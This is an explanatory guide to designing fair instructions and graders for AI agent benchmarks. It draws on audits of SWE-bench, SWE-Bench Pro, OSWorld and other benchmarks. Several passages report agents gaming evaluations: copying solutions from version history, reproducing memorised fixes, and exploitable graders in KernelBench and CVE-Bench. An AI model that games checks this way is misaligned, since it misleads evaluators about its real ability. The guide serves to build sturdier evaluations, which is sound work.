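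Another reason Bercovich prefers short instructions is that every extra word may introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. He is wary of instructions written by AI models, which he finds long and over-structured. A full page of precise requirements can look thorough and still be wrong if nobody has checked the details. He advises being "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary". If an instruction allows several reasonable results, the author must either write a grader that accepts them all or narrow the instruction. He thinks narrowing the instruction is usually easier, because graders are the hard part.

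### False difficulty

Task writers who delete hints until the models fail lower the score without making the problem any harder. Suppose an instruction leaves three details open, each with two equally sensible readings, and the grader accepts only one reading of each. Even a perfectly skilled agent would have to guess, and would pass only (1/2)³, or 12.5%, of its runs.

Bercovich suggests testing such tasks by adding the disputed fact to the instruction and running the agents again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent happened to know that fact. He then considers the task weak, even if the original wording was fair.

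Dan and colleagues repaired the instruction for a task that asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name could not be read, a hidden test required "Sample", taken from a folder called "Sample.app". The instruction didn't mention removing the ending, and even required agents to keep names exactly as they were. No agent had ever passed, but all five systems in the comparison did once the instruction mentioned removing the ending. The researchers also report results for a group of 27 repaired instructions. Before the repairs, every system they tried had failed 18 of the tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

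The repair test needs care, though, because finding a fact can be the skill under test. If an agent has to work out why a server keeps crashing, naming the faulty setting in the instruction will make the task easy even if the original instruction was fair. Fairness depends on whether the agent could have discovered the fact from the environment. Bercovich suggests checking the reference solution, which should run commands that reveal the fault before fixing it. If it doesn't, it may rely on something only the author knows.

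### When the gap is deliberate

Real users leave details out of their requests, and a good assistant should sometimes ask for them or decline to go ahead. An author can test this, but the test needs a different design from an ordinary task and its own success criterion.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by four things: the instruction I, the environment's starting state S₀, the evaluation function E, and the user's knowledge K, meaning what only the user can tell the agent. In an ordinary task, K is empty because the agent can find everything it needs in the instruction and the environment. By that standard, a task is accidentally underspecified when K is not empty but the agent has no user to ask.

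The researchers built their 516 tasks by removing details from complete ones. For instance, they changed "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" to "return the shirt I bought last week" and made sure the customer had bought several shirts that week. They recorded the missing fact in K as a question and its answer. A language model plays the user and gives the answer only if the agent asks for it. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user tells it to decide for itself. Since the researchers know what is missing, a program can check both whether the agent asked for it and whether the agent returned the right shirt.

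Other tasks in the set are impossible as stated, for example because the larger size is out of stock. The agent then has to report the problem and do whatever the user wants instead. In a third group, the agent must get approval before it takes a costly step. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, which rose to 78.1% when the researchers gave it the missing information at the start. Both models have since been overtaken, but that increase shows how much of the difficulty lay in dealing with the user.

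A criterion that rewards an agent only for asking questions would favour one that asks about everything. Anthropic advises testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it should not. *When and What to Ask* (2026) measures how often a model asks when a request is vague, how often it proceeds without asking when the request is clear, and how often it keeps asking after it has everything it needs. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, measures what share of the necessary facts the agent obtained and what share of its questions were necessary. The agents it tested phrased their questions well but often failed to notice when they needed to ask one.

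*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how different gaps in an instruction affect an agent's work. It adapts 48 base tasks from two existing benchmarks and gives each a complete instruction. Each task also has six variants, in which either the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing, making 336 instances in all. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is what the agent needs to know to produce it, such as which data source to trust, and the constraints are limits on what the agent may do.

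In one task, the complete instruction is to give the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to give "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal includes only the file's location. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times per instance, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and obeyed the original constraints.

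| Instruction | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal mostly failed to finish, while agents without clear constraints finished almost as often as before but broke the rules. The zero in the last row is little evidence of the agents' judgment, because the grader still enforced rules that the instruction no longer contained. In a scheduling task, for example, the researchers removed a ban on opening certain protected files and added advice to use any such material "that appears useful", but an agent that followed this advice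 still failed.

AM-Bench doesn't reward asking either. It records requests for clarification, but nobody answers them, so an agent that stops to ask a sensible question doesn't complete the task. The paper estimates the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete instruction. Success with a missing goal would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing constraints it would reach only 3.2%. This assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. The second figure is probably low because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that one exists.

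The gaps also changed how the models ranked. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete instructions, but their average success rates on incomplete ones ranked fourth and fifth out of five. Accidental gaps may therefore distort comparisons between models as well as lower all their scores.

### An instruction for the refund task

Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop has charged a customer $48 twice for one order. The shop's support agent can see orders, payments and the refund policy, and it can issue refunds and send emails. The manager's first attempt at an instruction is "sort out the double charge". It could mean any of these:

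- refund one of the two charges, $48 in all
- refund both charges, $96 in all
- give the customer $48 in store credit
- find out why the payment system charged twice, or pass the case to someone who can
- write to the customer and promise a refund

Most people would choose the first, but two experts writing graders could easily disagree about store credit, or about whether the shop should contact the customer.

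Replacing "sort out" with "refund" removes the readings in which the agent only investigates or makes a promise. "The double charge" could still mean $48 or $96, so "one of the charges" is better. "The duplicate charge" sounds more natural, but it suggests that one particular payment is the mistake, even though refunding either one returns the same amount to the customer. Some shops describe store credit as a refund, so the instruction also needs "to their card".

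An order number in the opening sentence identifies the payments the manager means, and the words "$48 twice" show why the agent can refund either charge. The manager also wants the customer to be told about the refund. "Let them know" might mean a phone call, a chat message or a draft for someone else to send, whereas "email them" means a sent email. Experts might disagree about whether the email needs an apology, so the instruction should ask for one if the grader will require it. The instruction should also ask for the refund amount and the date the money should arrive if the grader will require them. It doesn't have to give the date, because the agent can work that out from the refund policy.

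The manager would make the instruction worse by adding detail such as "open the payments page, select the second charge, enter 48.00, then write a polite email of no more than 100 words". The steps would turn the task into a test of following directions. "Then" would impose an order that doesn't affect the result, and a good email of 104 words would fail the word limit for no reason that matters to the shop. "Polite" is unnecessary because any competent support worker would assume it. The instruction also doesn't need to forbid cancelling the order, because both experts would fail an agent that refunded the customer and then didn't send the goods.

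The finished instruction reads:

> We charged a customer $48 twice for order 1187. Refund one of the charges to their card, and email them an apology that says how much they will get back and when.

The instruction doesn't specify which of the two charges to refund, whether to send the email before or after the refund, or how to word the apology. The manager has no preference about these, so the grader must accept any reasonable choice.

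## Writing tests for software tasks

In most software tasks, the grader is a set of tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the agent's code and compares the result with the correct one. If the agent has to write a function that adds two numbers, a test might call it with 2 and 3 and fail unless it returns 5. Tests take little compute to run and usually give the same result when repeated. But someone has to decide what each test compares, and the people who decided this for the best-known coding benchmarks were not thinking about agents.

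### How SWE-bench builds a task

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from issues (bug reports and feature requests) that programmers have already resolved. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a study of the benchmark's verdicts, describes 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. A programmer submits a fix as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Pull requests often include new tests along with the fix. The agent starts from the code as it was before the fix and writes its own set of changes, called a patch.

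The agent never sees the tests. They come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix, so they are meant to show whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the original fix, so they show whether the agent broke something that used to work. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

This design saves work because nobody has to write a grader and the original fix serves as the reference solution. Its weakness is that programmers wrote most of the fail-to-pass tests to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*). A programmer testing her own code can call a helper function by the name she just gave it, or copy the exact wording of her error message into the test.

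One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A date field crashed when somebody submitted an extremely large year, and the issue asked for a fix to the crash. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly the text "0-0-0". An agent could reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values instead, as the field already did for other invalid dates, but it would fail the test. The test does no harm within Django, because the project needs only one fix, but in a benchmark it wrongly fails every agent that fixes the crash by returning something else.

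### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on this set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

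*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. OpenAI first ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 problems that the model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict and enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the problem description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

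OpenAI's example of a strict test comes from pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. The tool ignored type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The person who reported this gave a short class in which the variable `a` had the hint `str`, and wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

There are many ways to write this feature. The original programmer put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the description never mentions the name. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any tests in that file. An agent that produces perfect diagrams but gives its function a different name therefore gets the same result as an agent that does nothing.

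The second example comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

x^n ≡ a (mod p)

which means that x^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reported a missing answer for `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Since 17 × 17 is divisible by 17, the remainder is 0, and x = 0 is a solution because 0^5 is also 0. The function did not return it. An agent can fix this by adding the root 0 whenever a is divisible by p.

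However, the original pull request resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three. The programmer had also made the function work for composite moduli, meaning values of p that are not prime. The benchmark's description contains only the issue about the missing root. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI looked only at problems that its model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, would be faulty, so the true share is at least that high. A model can pass a problem with a strict test if it happens to choose the name that the test expects, so the sample may have missed such problems. Problems with weak tests were even less likely to be included,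 since weak tests make a problem easier to pass.

Aggarwal and Hu later used two AI models to check all 500 problems for overly strict tests, and flagged 117 (23%). They define a fault differently from OpenAI, but their result is consistent with a minimum of 16.4%.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's makers had tried to prevent the problem of unstated details. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of ways to judge code fixes, explains that they added requirements and interfaces (the parts of the code that other code uses, such as a function's name and inputs) to each task description. The makers acknowledged that their tests could still reject valid alternatives.

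*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's July audit of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

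The faults fell into four main types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of an implementation that the instruction doesn't specify.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

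A task's description and its tests can contradict each other over a single character. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the description called for one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Overly strict tests and underspecified instructions can be hard to tell apart, because both are mismatches between the test and the instruction. OpenAI used to call the second type "wide tests", blaming the tests, but now blames the instruction. The task author has to decide which side to repair. In the sympy task, the author could either add the two missing issues to the description or delete their tests. In the pylint task, changing the test to examine the diagram would be better, since users who want a diagram don't care about the name of a function.

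Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so OpenAI's estimate may be too low. Aggarwal and Hu checked all 731 tasks and flagged 35% for strict tests alone. However, they could not measure their method's false alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro because they had no set of tasks there known to be sound.

### How models pass broken tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This seems at first to contradict the audit, because no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

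Weak tests explain some of the difference, because they count as a fault but make a task easier. For 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark, the engineers most often named weak tests as the main problem. Subtracting these from the 34.1% they judged broken leaves 24.7% with faults that should make a task harder. A model that failed those tasks and passed all the others would score 75.3%, which is still five points, or about 37 tasks, below the best score. The same calculation with the agent-assisted review, which found weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, gives a limit of 76.7% and a difference of about 26 tasks. The best model probably failed some of the sound tasks too, in which case it passed even more of the faulty ones.

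Some of these passes may come from good guesses. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and an agent that has studied a project's conventions will sometimes make the same choices as its programmers.

A model may also have memorised the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django had introduced it in version 4.1. The model had recalled this later change to the project and used it to meet the unstated requirement.

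OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more systematically. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorised details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced a fix to Django's username rules, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

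Other agents look up the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied the solution from a project's version history. The Decoder reports that replacing this one benchmark changed which agent ranked first.

The effect of memory is easy to overstate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle a long series of requests on the same project, found that three Claude models could reproduce 14–19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. Yet they did not measurably complete more of the work in the projects they had memorised. The margins of error were 12 to 18 percentage points, so a sizeable effect is still possible. Memory should matter most where the tests require something the instruction leaves out, because without it even a skilled agent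 can only guess, whereas the same agent could work out the answer from a complete instruction.

### Measuring what the tests require and the instruction omits

An audit by six engineers per task is too expensive to repeat for every benchmark. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, therefore built an automatic one. Ding uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for cases in which passing the tests requires information that the description never states. (Software engineers call whatever decides whether a program's output is correct an oracle.)

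The audit reads the test code without running it. For each scored test, it lists every name, file path and exact piece of text that the test depends on. It then classifies each item to find those that the description doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer. In the pylint task, `get_annotation` would be one. On test data held back during development, 89.2% of the dependencies the audit reported were real, and it found 92.9% of all the real ones.

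Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages and 35 published runs. In 25 of the stages, at least one test depended on a name or path that the agent had no fair way to know. Build units (parts of a program that are compiled together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one.

The 32-point difference could partly reflect harder work in the first group, so Ding also ran a more direct test. This test started from the reference solution, which is correct by definition, and withheld a single hidden name. The tests for that unit then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases. An agent can therefore fail because of one missing name even if the rest of its work is perfect. Removing the affected tests largely preserved the benchmark's ranking of agents but shifted scores within individual projects, where the tests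 had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

In four other benchmarks, such gaps affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none when the benchmark's makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. An author can apparently avoid most of these gaps by writing the instruction and the tests together.

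Besides specific names and exact text, hidden tests can require behavior that the issue doesn't ask for. In another Django issue from Aggarwal and Hu's study, a filter was supposed to join two pieces of text, one of them "lazy", meaning that Django produces it only when needed. A fix inside the filter resolves the issue but fails a hidden test that also requires the plus sign to work on two lazy whole numbers.

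To find cases like this, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests. They asked whether the tests would accept every correct fix by a competent developer who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, a question close to the two-expert test for instructions. They counted tests as too strict only if both models flagged them. On tasks labelled in earlier audits, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

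The researchers then checked their flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. This time, 61% passed. That doesn't prove they were all correct, because loosening any test makes it easier to pass. When they had the model loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. The researchers inspected some of those and found that most fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered.

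If a test is so strict that it fails correct solutions, loosening it carelessly can make it pass incorrect ones. One of the loosened tests accepted any absolute file path that named pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which would be wrong.

### Tests that are too weak

An overly strict test is harder to detect than a weak one. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is weak, but when a patch fails, either the patch or the test may be wrong.

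SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so an agent can break something covered by another test file and still pass. The tests that do run cover only a few examples of the behaviour they check.

Estimates of how often agents pass tests without a correct patch vary. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents did so on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu summarise another study, which strengthened the tests and then rejected about 20% of the top 30 agents' passing patches. *SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% of passing patches. These figures don't show a trend, because the first is a share of tasks and the other two are shares of patches. They also depend on how hard the researchers looked for errors.

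The method behind the last figure may count some good patches as wrong. For each patch that had passed, an auditor in the SWE-Proof study wrote new tests to distinguish it from the original fix. A test counted against the patch if the patch failed it and the original fix passed. But a patch can differ from the original in ways that the issue leaves open, so an auditor could count a fix for the Django date field as wrong because it didn't return "0-0-0".

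*TestJack* has a stricter procedure for auditors. They must show that the new test fails on the agent's code and passes on an independent source of correct behaviour, preferably a trusted implementation. They must also quote the exact clause of the instruction that requires the behaviour. Requiring the quote excludes arbitrary differences, and it is a good rule for anyone who adds tests to an existing task.

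A repair in *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering less common programming languages, meets this condition. The original tests for one task checked only five of the failure types the code had to handle, and they accepted an incorrect patch. The repaired tests cover the remaining types, which the instruction had explicitly required, and reject the patch.

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that run during testing. Low coverage is a useful warning because a test can't find a fault in code that never runs, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the tests would catch faults. For example, a test might call a sales tax function but never check the result. Every line of the function would run, and the test would pass whatever the function returned. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where tests fall short*, note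 that programmers who rely on statement coverage alone may detect only 10% of faults.

Mutation testing gives better information. The tester deliberately introduces errors into a correct program, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and counts how many of the altered programs the tests reject. An altered program that passes points to something the tests don't check, unless it behaves exactly like the original, in which case it should pass. Maton and colleagues consider the method effective but resource-intensive, since a computer has to run the tests on every altered program and a person has to examine those that pass.

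### Testing with random inputs

Some programs have so many possible inputs that choosing examples by hand makes little sense. In fuzz testing, a computer generates inputs at random, runs both the agent's code and a trusted reference on them, and compares the outputs. This method accepts any implementation that computes the right results, but how well it works depends heavily on which inputs the computer generates.

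KernelBench, which tests whether models can write kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), used this method with too narrow a range of inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that this made it overestimate the models' ability to write correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues use the function relu(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, to show how random inputs can fail. If all the inputs happen to be negative, the correct answer is always 0, so a program that ignores its input and always returns 0 will pass every test. Tests therefore have to use inputs that affect the output. Zhu and colleagues also want the inputs to cover different data types, ranges of values and arrangements in memory, as well as unusual cases such as an empty list.

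Adding more inputs of the same kind helps only slowly with rare faults. As an invented example, suppose an agent's program gives a wrong answer for one input in a thousand. The chance that n random inputs reveal the fault is

1 − 0.999^n

With 100 random inputs, the chance of finding the fault is about 10%, and it takes roughly 3,000 to reach 95%. If the fault appears only when the input is exactly zero, even 3,000 random decimals between −1 and 1 will almost certainly miss it, but one hand-picked test with zero would find it.

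KernelBench also left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them instead of computing them, whatever inputs the tests used.

### Tests that accept any correct implementation

A task author can avoid many of these faults by testing the program the way its users would use it. For the pylint task, this means running the diagram tool on a small class and looking at the diagram. If the tests must call a particular function, the instruction has to name that function but need not name its helper functions. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) similarly distinguishes interfaces that an agent would otherwise have to guess from choices about how to write the code.

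The author should then go through the tests one comparison at a time and find the words in the instruction that justify each one. The prompt that Aggarwal and Hu wrote for their AI judges works equally well for people. The reviewer marks each requirement as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open, then tries to describe a reasonable fix that would violate each open requirement. If the reviewer can describe one, the author has to change the test or the instruction, even if most programmers would probably have made the same choice as the test's author.

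In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build the server side of applications, one AI agent tries to write harder tests and a second compares them with the documents that the tested agent can see. The second agent rejects any test whose expected behaviour those documents don't uniquely support. The most common reason for rejection was that the test writer had read too much into the task. This suggests that task authors should be particularly suspicious of tests they add late to make a task harder.

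Loosening a test requires thinking about what the test was for. In the Django date task, the author could replace the requirement for "0-0-0" with a check that a huge year no longer causes a crash. That would accept the alternative fix, but it would also accept code that silently turned the huge year into today's date. A better test would submit the form and check that the program keeps running and rejects the date as invalid. Both fixes should pass this test, and code that substitutes today's date should fail.

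*Longtail-SWE* describes a real repair of the same kind. A task required a program to accept descriptions in one text format. The tests checked this, but they also required the program to convert descriptions written in another format, which the instruction had not requested. The repaired tests dropped the conversion requirement but still required the program to preserve descriptions in the first format exactly.

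Aggarwal and Hu list conditions that a loosened test should meet. At least one fail-to-pass test must still fail on the unrepaired code, the reference solution must pass everything, and patches that passed before must still pass. They admit that these conditions don't stop a test from becoming too loose, so the test writer should also keep a few plausible but wrong patches and check that the new test rejects them.

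Sometimes a new test fails on the reference solution. The test may be wrong, but *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of test writing, has reviewers consider other explanations before they discard it. The instruction may be ambiguous or contradict the reference solution. The test may also have crashed before it reached the program, for example because a file was missing, in which case the failure is not evidence of a problem with the instruction or the solution. An author who deletes every such test without checking why it failed will lose some useful warnings about the instruction.

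Finally, the tests have to give the same result on the same code. Some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Running the reference solution many times in the environment the agents will use should reveal most of these problems.

### Checking the quality of the code

As METR's comparison with maintainers showed, code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. Some of their other demands can also be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) builds 303 tasks around constraints taken from reviewers' comments on real pull requests. In each task, one set of tests checks whether the repair works and another checks whether it obeys the constraint. Each task also includes a patch that violates the constraint, so the task's author can check that the second set rejects it.

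The agents in the experiment received the constraints along with the task, but 221 of the 644 repairs that worked (34%) still violated them. Tests that checked only function would have passed all 644. The violation rate might be lower on ordinary issues, because Li designed the tasks around such constraints.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, goes further and tries to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent also receives the project's general guidelines on testing and style.

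The grader combines several kinds of check:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests |
| Does the project still build and follow its formatting rules? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Are the agent's own tests meaningful? | The agent's tests must fail on the old code |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | Limits on files, on the size of the change and sometimes on where in a file it falls |
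| Is the code well written? | A model judge with written criteria |

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A criterion is a blocker if they would refuse a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so a well-written patch that doesn't work earns no partial credit. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of all the criteria the patch meets.

A simple way to check the agent's own tests is to run them on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't be detecting the fault the agent was supposed to fix. But a test that fails on every version of the program would also satisfy this check, so a task author who uses it should also confirm that the same tests pass on the agent's finished code.

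FrontierCode sometimes has a language model adapt the tests to the agent's patch before running them, so that code isn't rejected for not using a name the task didn't state. In the pylint task, the model could replace `get_annotation` with whatever the agent had called its function. But the model could also weaken the tests, as happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen theirs.

Quality criteria can also be too strict. In one task, the agent had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The user would see the same text, but the patch failed a blocker. Lu and colleagues argue that somebody might later change where `LOG_WARNING` prints, which would split the message in two. Their reason is sensible, and the instruction did require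 the function in every warning, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch and mentioned the point in a comment. The task author therefore needs to be sure that such a criterion deserves to be a blocker.

To find criteria like this, each author checks that a correct solution different from the reference passes, then tries to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete one past the grader. Cognition says that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though elsewhere in the announcement it applies the 81% to false positives and false negatives together. The company measured this itself, and it keeps the tasks private so that models can't memorise them. This also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the kind of audit that exposed the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Keeping the tasks private doesn't entirely prevent copying, because the projects behind them are public.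 According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the newer version lets agents use the internet but gives a zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

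## Checking the end state and short answers

An agent that moves a meeting, files an expense claim or cancels an order changes a database record, a file or a program's settings. Like most office tasks, these don't produce code that a grader can run. A program can grade them by checking what the agent changed in the end state, without relying on the agent's closing message.

Checking the underlying records is usually safer than checking the screen. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of tasks on Android phones, reads files, settings and app databases wherever it can, because these are more stable than an app's appearance. If an app keeps its data in a database, the grader checks which rows the agent added and deleted. *OS-Omni* (2026), which includes iPhone tasks, reads the browser's history and open tabs, so its grader can distinguish an agent that opened a web page from one that only typed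 the address.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires such a grader to accept every successful end state and detect unwanted changes. It also requires a target that an agent is unlikely to reach by accident.

### One correct database

The simplest method is to store one correct final database and compare the agent's database with it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's written policy.

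In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Her script tells her to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much she would save each way. The only correct change is to return the bottle and refund a particular credit card. The score for a run is

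r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise they are 0, so the agent has to get both right.

Comparing whole databases is quick and catches any unwanted change to the records, but it works only if exactly one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues therefore specified each customer's wishes so that only one outcome was correct, tried the task with an agent, and reworded the script until they found no more ambiguity. Such a benchmark can't include a customer who doesn't mind which card gets the refund. The method is still in use, for example in the benchmark from *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

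The company's policy can also allow two different outcomes. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks in which the expected outcome wasn't the only correct one. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Its developers rewrote customers' scripts or the expected actions but didn't change the policy. Two of the tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, and the new version allows a workaround in one but not the other. That may settle both tasks, but the clause will still be ambiguous for anyone who writes a new task that depends on it.

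Yao and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match doesn't prove success. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before processing a return. The final database is the same whether or not the agent asked, so only the transcript shows whether it did.

### Accepting every good result

A desktop task rarely has just one acceptable end state. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, therefore has a separate checking function for each task. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes an OSWorld task as an instruction, a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards and returns a score. The script fetches the relevant part of the end state, such as a document or a setting, and compares it with what the task's author expected.

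Task authors don't always anticipate every valid result. In the audit of failed runs described earlier, Dong and colleagues found that OSWorld's scripts had rejected valid work in 8 of 57 cases (14.0%). In two more, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asks for the computer's battery percentage, but the folder that should hold this information was empty on the virtual machine. The runs came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition released in July 2025, so these faults remained after a round of corrections. *VeriCUA* (2026), which tests an AI verifier on the same benchmark, also reports errors in OSWorld's scripts. The verifier appeared to have wrongly passed 28 runs, but in about 18 of them OSWorld's script was wrong.

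One AndroidWorld task is to set the screen brightness to maximum, and the official check requires a value of 255. The phone displays 100% for anything from 249 to 255, so an agent can do what a person would do and still fail. Another check requires a file name without an extension, although the note-taking app adds ".md" by default. *ScopeAct* (2026) corrected five such checks. The corrections changed at most 12 of 348 results for any agent, or 3.4 percentage points. One agent gained 12 successes and another gained six, a difference that could reverse a close ranking.

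A task author can avoid this fault by writing down what makes a result correct ("the phone shows 100%") before looking at the value one solution produced. Doing the task through different menus or programs will reveal other acceptable values.

Graders also go wrong when they check for a sign of the right action instead of its result. For some tasks, WebArena Verified, a corrected edition of the browser benchmark WebArena, detects success by looking for a request that the browser sends. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent can instead create the requested forum post through the site's API. The post then exists, but the grader never receives the expected browser request.

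CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, had the opposite problem. One type of attack uses a SLEEP command to make a database pause, and the grader searched the database's log for that word. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

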